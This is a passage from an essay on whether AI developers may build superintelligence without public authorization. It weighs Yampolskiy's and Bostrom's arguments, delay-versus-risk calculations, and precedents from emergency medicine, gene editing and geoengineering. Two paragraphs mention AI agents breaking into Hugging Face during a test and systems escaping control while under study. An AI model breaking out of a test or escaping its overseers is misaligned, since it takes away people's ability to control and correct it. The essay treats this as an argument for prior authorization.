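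The two reasons rarely conflict over an unconscious patient, because almost everyone would want the treatment, but they conflict badly over superintelligence. A developer who relies on people's interests has to show that the gamble is good for them, and many of them would deny that it is.

An objector might also complain that "ask first" is dishonest if nobody can ever satisfy it, because it is then really a ban. That is fair, and critics who believe authorization will never be possible should say openly that they want a ban. But most obstacles in the historical record and the deliberation experiments were missing institutions, missing verification tools and unwilling governments. If those are the obstacles, the prohibition lasts only until somebody removes them.

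People can also make a duty impossible to fulfil through their own choices. In 1984 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagined a man who promises to meet someone at six but goes to a five o'clock film at a cinema more than an hour from the meeting place. By the time the film starts he can no longer keep his promise, but it would be odd to say that he no longer ought to. Some philosophers take such cases as evidence against the principle that ought implies can, and others say that he violated his duty when he left for the cinema. Either way, he cannot use the distance as an excuse. An AI company is in a similar position if it moves too fast for any legislature to follow and then says there is no time to seek authorization.

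### People who would say no

Suppose your neighbour wants to cut down a tree on your land while you are on an expedition and out of reach. He can truthfully say that he could not get your consent. He can also say this if you are at home and love the tree, but then he only means that you refused.

Much of the evidence suggests that the companies are closer to the second situation. In a Future of Life Institute poll, for example, most of the Americans surveyed did not want superintelligence under present conditions. Truthdig goes further and predicts that the public would probably end the whole project if it could vote on increasingly powerful AI. The main support for this is surveys in which people say they are more concerned than excited about AI, or dislike it at work. But people can be concerned about a technology without wanting to abolish it, and about a billion people use ChatGPT every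 month, so the prediction seems doubtful for ordinary chatbots. It is more plausible for superintelligence, though nobody has held such a vote.

An objector can reply that these refusals come from people who know too little for their answers to count. But ignorance undermines consent more than it undermines refusal. A patient who does not understand an operation cannot validly agree to it, but the surgeon still cannot operate if she refuses. Similarly, if publics cannot understand superintelligence, their refusal may still be binding even though their agreement cannot give permission.

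Whether to respect an uninformed refusal is less clear for collective decisions than for surgery. A patient who refuses surgery out of confusion harms mainly herself, but a majority that rejects a technology out of confusion also takes it away from a minority who understood it and wanted it. So an uninformed public refusal deserves some weight, but it is also a reason to inform people and ask them again.

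### Yampolskiy's argument

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has a stronger version of the restraint reply, which does not depend on how many people there are or whether states cooperate. Its main premise, which he defended in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), is that nobody can consistently predict the specific decisions of a system smarter than humans, even if they know its goals. He argues that if you could always predict the system's decisions, you could make the same decisions yourself and would be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the assumption that it is more intelligent.

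In interviews, Yampolskiy has added that people can consent only to what they comprehend, and since nobody can comprehend what an unpredictable system will do, nobody can consent to it. He concludes that building one is an unethical experiment on human subjects. If he is right, neither a citizens' assembly nor a unanimous vote of eight billion people could provide that consent, and the laboratories' own scientists could not consent even for themselves.

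The proof is valid for specific decisions, but people rarely need to predict those. I cannot predict a strong chess program's next move, because if I could, I would play as well as it does, but I can predict that it will beat me. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If engineers could establish that human flourishing was reliably a system's goal, we might be able to predict the rough outcome without knowing any of the steps. Yampolskiy also doubts that anyone can control a superintelligence. That is a separate claim, and his conclusion depends on it.

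People also agree to things whose outcome nobody can foresee. A volunteer in the first human trial of a drug understands that it may help or harm her and that nobody, including the doctors, knows the odds. Someone could say the same about superintelligence: "It may kill everyone, nobody can tell me how likely that is, it may also cure my illness, and I accept." I don't see why this could not be informed consent to a gamble.

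A person whose Faust parameter is 2% would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction, but she cannot tell whether superintelligence is within that limit if nobody knows the odds. Cautious people would then refuse, and adventurous ones might accept. So Yampolskiy's argument gives a good reason to expect little consent under present knowledge, but it doesn't show that consent is impossible. It also forbids more than most critics intend. Häggström would presumably let a well-informed majority approve a system that experts had shown to be safe, whereas on Yampolskiy's reasoning no approval would ever be valid.

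### The people who die while the rest wait

Holding back superintelligence also exposes people to death without their agreement. Bostrom (2026) makes this case in most detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He says the claim that everyone dies if nobody builds it is as true as the claim that everyone dies if somebody does. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence that shares our aims to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison Yampolskiy and the writer Tam Hunt had made.

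His simplest model compares life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Suppose building superintelligence immediately has a probability x of killing everyone. Doing so still raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

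He does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. His later models let people wait while safety research reduces the danger, and most of them favour delays of months or a few years. In the basic version, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r),

where m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m<sub>1</sub> the rate after it, and r the rate at which research shrinks the risk. Bostrom sets m<sub>0</sub> at 1/40 and m<sub>1</sub> at 1/1,400. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk every year, r is about 0.22, and the launch should come when the risk reaches 9.8%. Starting from a 20% risk, that means waiting about three years. Starting from 5%, it means not waiting at all.

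The death rate in this calculation is too high for estimating the effect of a short delay. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it would mean about 200 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year. Most people die in old age, so fewer would die during a short delay than a constant rate implies. With today's actual rate of about 0.76%, the formula gives a launch once the risk has fallen to about 3%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows to about eight years. People would still die during the wait, but the case for haste becomes much weaker.

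We can do a similar calculation without a formula. The United Nations put the world's population at about 8.2 billion in 2024, so a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide in 16 months. If superintelligence ended all death the day it arrived, a 16-month delay that removed the 1% risk completely would lose as many lives as it saved. The table repeats this calculation for other risks, including the 2022 tournament's medians for superforecasters (0.38%) and AI specialists (3%), which are again only stand-ins for the risk of a particular project.

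| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Equivalent in years of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 31 million | 0.5 |
| 1% | 82 million | 1.3 |
| 3% | 246 million | 4.0 |
| 10% | 820 million | 13 |

The last column gives the longest delay that would save at least as many lives as it lost if it removed the risk entirely. Delays usually remove only part of a risk, so the longest justified delay is usually shorter than the one in the table. But the table also assumes that AI would end all death at once, which no AI will do. If AI only halved the death rate, every figure in the last column would double. If AI did end all death, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost whenever it lowered the risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

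The calculation also leaves out future generations, because Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist. He notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays can be best if we count everyone who might live later and the delay reduces the risk.

### Why the sum does not settle who may decide

A surgeon who correctly calculates that an operation would add ten years to a patient's life expectancy still needs her consent. Bostrom himself describes a patient deciding whether to have surgery, and says that her choice depends on her tolerance for risk and how she values future years. If we take his comparison seriously, it supports the critics, because at present AI developers, who are in the surgeon's position, are making the decision.

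The comparison also treats humanity as a single patient, though its members have different interests, as Bostrom acknowledges in a later section. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so he thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch. A healthy 25-year-old has time to let safety research continue for a decade. Adding up everyone's life expectancy does not justify making the 25-year-old accept the risk for the sake of the 80-year-old, or making the 80-year-old die waiting. Societies settle such conflicts through politics, and those with the most at stake normally get a say.

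Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and calls the omission elitist. He also thinks the model ignores what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd, and that few would name even 1%. This is a guess that surveys could test. But he is right that many people care about their grandchildren or humanity's survival in ways that an estimate of their own remaining years does not capture.

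Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing an escape route, since Bostrom can answer that he only calculated what one moral view implies. This seems too harsh. Bostrom states that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations", and philosophers can legitimately work out what one view implies. The limitation matters when somebody else uses the paper to justify a decision. The paper can help show that going ahead might be good for people, but that is different from showing that a company may impose it on them.

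An open question is whether delaying a cure imposes death in the sense that building a dangerous machine does. As with the dying woman who wanted to veto a pause, the answer seems to depend on whether a company stops by choice or a government forces it to.

### When others will build anyway

A developer can accept the argument so far and still answer that its own restraint would save nobody. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Altman told employees in September 2026 that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories, but that the companies still hesitate because of antitrust law and Chinese competition.

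If others will certainly build superintelligence just as dangerously, one company's withdrawal does not reduce the risk. But this is rarely the case, because an additional racer usually makes the others hurry and cut corners. In the earlier example where a second racer raises the risk from 10% to 15%, staying out would prevent 410 million expected deaths. The reply that others will build it anyway is strongest for a company that is more careful than its rivals and far enough ahead to influence them, but every leading laboratory has a motive to believe it fits that description.

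Bernard Williams invented a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only outcomes matter, George should apparently accept. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. Whether or not he was right, George's situation does not change whether the weapons are permissible. A laboratory that says "better us than them" has given a reason for taking part, but the people at risk have still not agreed to the risk.

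The futility argument also fails when we apply it to all the companies together. Each can truthfully say that the others would continue without it, but the group could stop if its members reached an agreement. The principle that ought implies can may therefore excuse one company from preventing superintelligence, since it cannot do that alone. It does not excuse the company from seeking an agreement, supporting a law that binds its competitors or telling the public what it knows. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes a company that has begun to do some of this.

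A company could still argue that it must keep building to have any influence on the agreement. This is plausible up to a point, because governments listen to the companies at the frontier. But it justifies keeping pace with competitors only while the company uses its influence to push for restraint, and outsiders would need some way to check that it does.

### Who authorizes a ban, and who runs it

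If exposing people to a risk requires authorization, then perhaps forbidding them to build something does too. Nobody has asked people worldwide whether they want to give up superintelligence either. A supporter of development can therefore apply the restraint reply to a ban and argue that nobody may impose one without authorization.

This confuses abstaining with prohibiting. A company doesn't need permission to withhold a product, so the restraint reply, as a claim about what developers ought to do, doesn't require a ban. A ban does need authorization, but ordinary democratic authorization may be enough. A legislature has the power to forbid its own citizens to build something, and they can vote it out. Enforcing a ban abroad is harder to justify. A treaty between the United States and China cannot bind a country that refuses to sign, and if the two governments destroyed that country's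 data centres to enforce it, they would seriously harm people who never consented. Anyone who supports such enforcement has to argue that preventing extinction justifies force without consent, and so concede that the need for consent can sometimes be overridden.

Dean Ball worries about who would hold power under a ban. He argued in his debate with Tegmark on Shapira's podcast that safety research requires building much of a superintelligence. If so, only an approved group could do that research. He feared "a monopoly, perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind".

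Bostrom makes both halves of this argument more precise. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the first systems with human-level abilities exist, because researchers can then test those systems directly. If so, a ban that halted development before that point would prevent the most useful safety research. He also worries that a national moratorium that exempted the military would move the work to people with less oversight and more interest in weapons, and that a strict global regime could drift toward totalitarianism.

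Critics have offered replies that each answer part of the worry. The blogger Mowshowitz relays a point from a commentator named Simeon, that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without concentrating power in anyone's hands. This is true of human cloning, but nobody needs an approved group of cloners to discover whether cloning is safe. Mowshowitz also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who asks why the regime that Ball imagines would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark proposed licensing rather than a ban. American law lets any company build a nuclear reactor if it can show that the calculated risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, so several firms can compete. Licensing avoids a monopoly if more than one developer can meet the standard, which is uncertain for a system as expensive as superintelligence.

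The third reply is that racing also leads to a monopoly. *The perpetual technological cage* predicts that whichever countries build superintelligence first will stop others from following, by force if necessary, as the first nuclear powers tried to do with nuclear weapons. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring decisive power should therefore expect a monopoly under either policy. The choice is then between an approved project that answers to the governments that set it up and a race winner that answers to nobody. I find the first less alarming, although a treaty organization with inspectors, secrecy and superintelligence would be hard to keep accountable.

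Ball has become more concerned about private power. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that dangerous imbalances could arise if AI companies came to be worth $50 trillion. He has since moved to OpenAI, where he leads a team on the future of free societies. His first post for the team's blog, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball 2026), begins with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" are enough to resist "the encroaching spirit of power". That question applies at least as well to a company with superintelligence as to a government agency that forbids it. In an interview, *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (Berruezo 2026), Ball also rejected the idea that AI is a race, on which much of the case against slowing down depends.

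How much the monopoly should worry us depends on the probability of extinction, which Ball considers low. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that people who oppose restraint because they find the risk silly should ask what they would think if they changed their minds about the risk. Ball grants that extreme risks are a classic reason for preventive policy, so in that case he might accept a licensing body with all its faults. If the risk were 0.01%, I would share his preference for fewer controls.

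### Electricity and the atmosphere

If nobody had been allowed to introduce a dangerous technology without public consent, we might have no electricity. Early electric wiring killed people, many feared it, and no world referendum approved it. This kind of objection led Häggström to abandon the universal veto.

But electricity was authorized. Edison's company needed permission from New York's aldermen to dig up the streets for its cables, and got it in 1881. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died on the overhead wires in front of a crowd, and the city had unsafe wires cut down in the following months. A local government gave permission, then changed the rules when it saw the results. Most critics ask for this kind of authorization, so the objection hardly counts against them, though it does count against requiring everyone's agreement.

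Ball defends this sequence of building, learning and then regulating. Tegmark agrees that it worked for cars and fire, but argues that it stops working once a technology is powerful enough that "one mistake was one too many". He thinks hydrogen bombs are past that point, and he reminded Ball that no American, however trustworthy, may buy one. He places most AI products below that point, including self-driving cars and software that predicts protein shapes. On this view, the restraint reply applies only to the few systems that might escape human control.

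A better example for the objectors is the fear during the Manhattan Project that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction that would burn the atmosphere and kill everyone. Häggström recounts that three physicists examined the question closely and found this very unlikely, but their 1946 report, dated after the first test in July 1945, still called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

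The project's leaders could not have asked the public, because the bomb was secret and the war was still going on. Consent was impossible, and they treated the impossibility as permission. A strict consent rule would have stopped the test for no good reason, at least if we set aside what the bomb was for. Such false alarms are a real drawback of the restraint reply. The drawback is limited, though, because physicists could calculate whether air would burn, and a few more months of work would probably have settled the question. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and AI specialists' estimates of the risk are very far from "almost certainly impossible". Häggström notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 contained a similar sentence about needing further research, and that the company released the model anyway.

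### What can be undone

People who favour waiting often argue that we can end a delay whenever we decide to, but we cannot reverse an extinction caused by unsafe superintelligence. If we wait and later discover that superintelligence would have been safe, we can still build it. Other things being equal, it makes sense to choose the mistake we can correct.

Other things are not quite equal, because a delay is permanent for those who die during it, which at the present rate is 62 million people a year. Someone with a terminal illness has reason to reject the claim that a delay is only a loss of time. After a delay, though, there are still people to build superintelligence, benefit from it or regret having waited. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion of us, as many as die in 132 years at the present rate, and no one would be born to replace them.

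A delay may also be harder to end than it looks, and Bostrom lists ways a pause could last indefinitely. A temporary moratorium could become permanent, especially if it makes the idea of superintelligence disreputable. Or a society might postpone the launch each time the date arrives. If the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, each new group will have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom also warns that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that progress would be sudden and more dangerous when the pause ended.

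These mechanisms are plausible, but some long pauses have ended. American regulators eventually lifted their ban on strep A vaccine trials, though by then it had probably led to many deaths. A pause can therefore be reversed, but it can do serious harm while it lasts. Legislators could make a pause easier to reverse by giving it an expiry date, whereas the treaty that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose would, according to Bostrom, have no time limit.

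Even so, the irreversibility of extinction doesn't justify waiting regardless of how many people die in the meantime. If the risk were one in a billion, then under the generous assumption that AI would end death, a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths and prevent about eight expected deaths.

### Choosing what happens when nobody decides

If authorization were really impossible, the default (what may happen when no decision has been authorized) would always apply, and no later vote could overturn it. The objectors and the critics therefore disagree largely about what the default should be.

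At present developers may build superintelligence unless somebody stops them. Nobody chose this arrangement specifically for superintelligence; it is how most countries treat new products. Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, complains that it leaves decisions about releases to chief executives "with enormous financial conflicts of interest". Those conflicts don't make their judgements wrong, but an arrangement that gives the final word to the people with the most to gain needs justification, and everyone else's inability to decide is a poor justification.

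The opposite default would forbid building until some procedure authorizes it, and nobody has chosen that for the world either. Since neither default rests on consent, we have to compare them on other grounds.

| Default | Result if nobody reaches a decision | Who gains by stalling | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers may build | They build | Developers | A catastrophe, possibly final |
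| Developers must wait for authorization | Nobody builds | Opponents of AI | Deaths that AI would have prevented, until the rule changes |
| Developers may take approved steps | Work stops after the last approved step | Whoever is content with that step | Danger in a step that seemed safe, or a needless delay |

If developers may build without authorization, they have little reason to pay for citizens' assemblies, verification research or anything else that would make authorization possible. If they had to wait for it, they would have a strong reason, just as drug companies pay for expensive clinical trials because they cannot sell the drug otherwise. Opponents of AI would then have a reason to obstruct the procedure, but they have far less money and influence than the companies, so their obstruction seems the smaller danger.

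The remaining row covers compromises. One is to proceed in steps, with as much authorization as we can get for each. A legislature might approve training up to some level of ability, set a limit on the total risk and require a new decision before the next level. The first approvals would come from the countries where the laboratories are, and later, riskier steps would need wider support. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström sets a target he had previously left open, consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". The ten most populous countries contain about 57% of humanity, so a treaty ratified by all ten would come near this in a loose sense, even though some of their governments are unelected.

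Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until human-level systems exist, then perhaps pause for months or a few years before deploying them fully. His stepwise plan includes no authorization, but one could add a vote at the pause. Its weakness is the assumption that most of the danger arrives with deployment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, before anybody had decided to release them. If a system can escape while researchers are studying it, authorization has to come before it is built. Bostrom also notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause for long unless its rivals agreed.

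The other compromise is to hold back until a procedure exists and then follow its result. Under Bostrom's most favourable assumptions, two years of restraint would lose 124 million lives, and it would save as many as it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points. That is half of the specialists' median estimate of the risk, and a reduction of that size seems achievable if the time goes into safety research. But it is four times the superforecasters' whole estimate, so someone who trusts them will think the delay loses too many lives, unless they also value everyone else's right to be asked.

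A rule like this must say what happens if the procedure never starts, because a government that dislikes AI could block it indefinitely. An expiry date would prevent this, but if the old default returned when the date passed, the companies would gain by delaying the procedure instead. It would be better for the decision to pass to national legislatures, which already exist and can at least decide for their own citizens. I think this form of restraint is more defensible than the stepwise plan for any project that might produce superintelligence, since a mistaken step there could leave no one alive to correct it. For weaker systems, whose accidents people would survive and could learn from, approval in steps seems enough.

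## Practice in other fields: what is done when consent cannot be obtained

Doctors, geneticists and climate scientists have also had to decide what to do when people cannot consent to a risk. Medicine has the most detailed rules, which allow some research without consent. Deliberately cooling the planet is the closest case to superintelligence, because nobody could opt out of that either, but governments have not yet settled on a rule for it.

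### Patients who cannot answer

In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg sentenced a group of Nazi doctors and officials for experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. Their judgment included ten principles for research on human beings, *The Nuremberg Code* (1947). The judges noted that defenders of human experimentation appeal to results "for the good of society" that cannot be obtained any other way. They accepted that well-conducted experiments can be ethical, but still held that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". *The Nuremberg Code* requires that subjects have the legal capacity to consent, are free from force and deceit, and understand the experiment well enough to decide.

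AI developers also appeal to benefits for society that we could not get otherwise, but the judges did not think such benefits could replace consent. Another of the ten principles forbids experiments that are likely to kill or disable the subjects, "except, perhaps," where the doctors are subjects too. Even if the heads of AI companies qualify for this exception because they would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, it relaxes only the limit on danger, and the subjects still have to consent.

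Taken literally, the judges' first principle rules out research on small children and unconscious patients. Later codes let parents and guardians consent for them, but this doesn't help when a patient's heart stops and he will die before a relative can be found. In the early 1990s American regulators took a strict view of consent even in such cases. *Research Without Consent* (2003) reports that resuscitation research essentially shut down for almost four years. Doctors still had to treat these patients, so patients continued to receive untested treatments while doctors learned less about which ones worked.

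The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ended the halt with a new rule, which its *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls a "narrow exception". The rule's current text is in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. An independent review board may approve a study without every participant's consent if a doctor not involved in the study agrees and every condition is met. The table gives the main conditions and an assessment of whether a company could meet them for a project that might produce superintelligence.

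| Condition for emergency research | Could a superintelligence project meet it? |
|---|---|
| The subjects' lives are in danger and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | Only for people who are already dying |
| Researchers need a study to learn whether the treatment is safe and works | Partly, since tests of weaker systems help, but there is no second Earth for a control group |
| The subjects' medical condition prevents them from consenting | No, most are conscious adults |
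| Treatment must start before anyone can reach their legal representatives | No, unless a rival is about to finish |
| Nobody can reasonably identify the subjects in advance | No, they are everyone alive |
| Earlier studies, including animal studies, suggest that the subjects themselves could benefit | Partly, since the benefits are plausible but nobody has tested a comparable system |
| The risks are reasonable given the subjects' condition and the usual treatment | Perhaps for the dying, but hardly for healthy people at a risk of several percent |
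| The study would be impracticable without the exception | Yes, if the alternative is asking every individual |
| Researchers define how long they have to act, and try to reach representatives in that time | Yes, by asking legislatures |
| Researchers seek consent where they can, and let relatives object where they cannot | They could ask, but could not exempt anyone who objected |
| Researchers consult the communities involved and publish the plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand | Yes |
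| Researchers publish the results afterwards | Only if people survive |
| An independent committee monitors the data | Yes, if it could see the data and recommend stopping |
| Subjects or their relatives can withdraw at any time | No |

Companies could meet many of the procedural conditions now by publishing their plans and risk estimates, consulting citizens' assemblies and giving outside monitors full access. They fail mainly on the conditions that explain why doctors may skip consent: the patient can't speak, nobody could have known that he would be the one to collapse, and he will probably die without help. The board must find that all of these conditions are met, and the impossibility of getting consent is only one of many requirements.

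It also matters why consent is impossible. Suppose a company wanted to add an experimental drug to a city's water supply and could truthfully say that it would never get every resident's signature. No review board could approve the study under this rule, because the residents are awake and the board knows who they are. Researchers may not go ahead without consent just because there are many subjects or because some would probably refuse.

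Defenders of AI development could answer with Bostrom's argument that everyone is already dying of old age. If ageing counts as a life-threatening situation, all of humanity meets the exception's first condition. But the exception is for people who need treatment before anyone can reach their families, and a healthy 25-year-old has decades in which somebody could ask her. A patient with weeks to live is a better case, but if researchers could expose only her to the risk, she could consent and they would not need the exception.

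When a review board decides that a study does not qualify, it must give its reasons to the sponsor, who must promptly tell the FDA and any other board considering a similar study. A sponsor therefore can't try one board after another without disclosing earlier rejections. If governments adopted the same rule for AI, a company that failed a safety review in one country could not hide this from regulators in another.

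*Research Without Consent* notes that researchers rarely used the exception in its first years. Later trials had mixed results. In one, paramedics treated 893 people for prolonged seizures with either an injection into a muscle or a drip into a vein. Seizures had stopped by arrival at hospital in 73% of the injection group and 63% of the drip group, according to results published in 2012. Another trial, of an artificial blood called PolyHeme, enrolled 714 injured patients between 2003 and 2006. Critics objected that some patients kept receiving it in hospital, where real blood was available. Within 30 days, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group had died, compared with 9.6% of the others. The difference could have been due to chance, but the FDA refused to approve the product.

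People who had heard about the PolyHeme trial and didn't want to take part could opt out by wearing a bracelet, but no one could opt out of an extinction caused by AI. The rules also protect some groups more than others. UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings* explains that a parallel government waiver, for research that the FDA does not regulate, excludes prisoners and pregnant women. An AI developer could not exclude these groups from the risk of extinction.

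### Children who inherit the change

Edits to a patient's blood cells affect only that patient, but edits to an embryo pass to the child's descendants, who cannot be asked for consent. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China hosted a summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organisers' statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), left the first kind of editing to existing regulators. They called it irresponsible to use the second kind, known as germline editing, to create children until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

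The organisers gave several reasons for treating germline editing more strictly. Scientists cannot easily predict how an edit will interact with other genes and the environment. Once a change had spread into the population, it would be hard to remove and would not stay within one country. Parents might also buy enhancements that made inequality permanent. The organisers still accepted laboratory research that edited human embryos, as long as nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy, and the academies were to revisit the question regularly.

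The Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions, scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". The geneticists could also answer Dean Ball's question about how research could continue under a ban, because they drew the line at pregnancy. Pregnancy is easy to recognize, and an edited embryo in a dish cannot harm anyone outside the laboratory. AI has no equally clear line, as the break-in at Hugging Face during a test showed.

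Critics doubted that anyone could tell when the second condition had been met. The organisers did not say whose consensus they meant, how broad it had to be or who would declare it. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group, criticised the summit's conclusion as "inconclusive" in *Human gene editing is a social and political matter*. If consensus means that nearly everybody agrees, probably no controversial medical technique has ever achieved it. The anonymous commenter made much the same complaint about the Statement on Superintelligence.

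The philosopher Françoise Baylis, one of the organisers, defended the condition in her book *Altered Inheritance* (2019). She thinks of consensus as a process in which people work towards a decision they can accept together, rather than as unanimity. This is a more reasonable goal, but it is still unclear when the process is over. The organisers could have avoided much of the trouble by naming a procedure, such as a vote in each country's parliament.

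The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui ignored the condition. In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, he announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to give them resistance to HIV, which their father carried. The girls gained little from this, because ordinary fertility treatment can already prevent a father from passing on the virus. The consent forms their parents signed described the project as AIDS vaccine development. A third edited child was born later, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

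The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned the experiment and recalled the 2015 conditions, but also said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. Some scientists and ethicists worried that the academies had moved from asking whether to proceed to asking how. In March 2019 Baylis, the geneticist Eric Lander and 16 others called in *Nature* for a global moratorium of perhaps five years. After that, a country that wanted to go ahead would announce its plans, consult other countries and establish that its own people broadly agreed. This makes the condition much easier to meet, because a single country can hold a vote. But one country's agreement would not be enough for superintelligence, since people in other countries would bear the same risk.

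The prohibition has mostly held. A 2020 survey of national policies found 75 countries that banned the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, called the practice "unacceptable at this time". In May 2025 three associations of gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year international moratorium. But commercial interest was growing. That year the American start-up Preventive, whose investors include Sam Altman, raised about $30 million to study whether scientists can edit embryos safely.

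This record gives some support to people who want a similar condition for AI, because scientists have largely respected a vague rule for more than a decade. But it is a limited precedent, because no government expected edited babies to give it power over its rivals, and the scientists were partly waiting for a safer technique anyway. Only three children are known to have been born in breach of the rule, and doctors can follow their health and help them if something goes wrong. Humanity could be unable to recover from a single breach that produced an uncontrollable superintelligence.

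### Does consent apply to the climate?

In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted and threw sulphur gases into the upper atmosphere. The gases formed particles that reflected sunlight, causing 0.5 °C of cooling for a few years, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*. Some scientists think aircraft could do the same deliberately to offset part of global warming. *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (Horton, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018) puts the direct cost at $5 to $50 billion a year, so a single rich country could pay for it. The effects would differ between regions, and no country could opt out.

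Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, examines what consent could mean for such a project. He distinguishes three kinds:

- Explicit consent means that people actually agree beforehand. He thinks it is practically impossible to obtain from everyone affected, and completely impossible from people who are not yet born.
- Implied consent means that we infer agreement from other choices, such as accepting a technology of similar risk. This requires a common measure of risk, which we lack when the probabilities are unknown, and it lets experts who claim to have the measure decide for everybody else.
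- Hypothetical consent is the kind that social contract philosophers rely on. Besides the familiar problem that nobody has actually agreed, Wong points out that people disagree about what a good life is, so they may not accept the same ideal conditions.

Wong does not conclude that geoengineering would be illegitimate. He calls it an "unwarranted leap" to infer from people's inability to decide directly that they cannot consent at all. He traces the demand for explicit consent to a belief in participatory democracy, in which citizens decide things themselves. Someone who prefers representative democracy might be satisfied with a decision by institutions that people would accept. He leaves open which kind of democracy is right.

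Critics of AI companies therefore need to explain which procedure would be enough and why, not just object that nobody asked for consent. Häggström began to do this when he gave up the veto that Hansson describes. But Wong's argument does not help the companies much, because it shows that there may be several ways to make a decision legitimate, and a company that decides alone has used none of them.

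### Does democracy fit?

Szerszynski, Kearnes and colleagues (2013), in *Why solar radiation management geoengineering and democracy won't mix*, argue that spraying particles into the stratosphere, in any form they can foresee, would strain democracy. They borrow the political theorist Langdon Winner's idea that some technologies suit certain kinds of political order. An atom bomb, for example, needs a central chain of command and extensive surveillance.

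They expect solar geoengineering to favour closed, central control because somebody would have to manage it for the whole planet over a long time, with little room for dissent. Once it began, people would blame it for every unusual flood or drought, and scientists could not settle who was right, so compensation would be hard to arrange. A government might also use it for military or commercial reasons after the public had approved it to protect poor countries, which would undermine the earlier consent. Finally, they expect patents and contracts to shape the research, and mention a British project that abandoned a field trial in 2011, partly because of a patent application involving one of its team.

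They also observe that nobody could fully test the method without using it, so any deployment would also be an experiment. The point is also strong for superintelligence, although developers can learn something from weaker systems.

Horton and colleagues reject the claim that geoengineering must be undemocratic. They think its political effects would depend on choices that people have not made yet, and they deny that democracy includes a right to opt out. Factory owners can't exempt themselves from a pollution law just because they voted against it, and a state in which everyone could do so would be unable to solve any shared problem. In their view, critics have confused the ordinary consent of the governed with prior informed consent, a stricter standard that we use in a narrow range of cases such as medical research. They also think we should compare two imperfect worlds, one with geoengineering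 and one without, rather than judge geoengineering against a perfect democracy.

This seems right as a general account of democracy, and it supports the collective authorization that most critics of AI companies ask for. If Horton and colleagues are right, that demand is easier to meet than supporters of the impossibility objection believe. But two of their points don't apply to extinction. They doubt that geoengineering would violate fundamental rights more than taxes or conscription do, and it would be odd to say the same of a substantial chance of killing everyone. They also rely on voters' power to reverse a policy later, and voters could not reverse extinction.

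Horton and colleagues regard deployment by one state, or a few, against the wishes of the others as a threat to democracy, because people would have no meaningful say in a decision that greatly affects them. A handful of AI companies are in roughly this position, and they are not even states.

### The call for non-use

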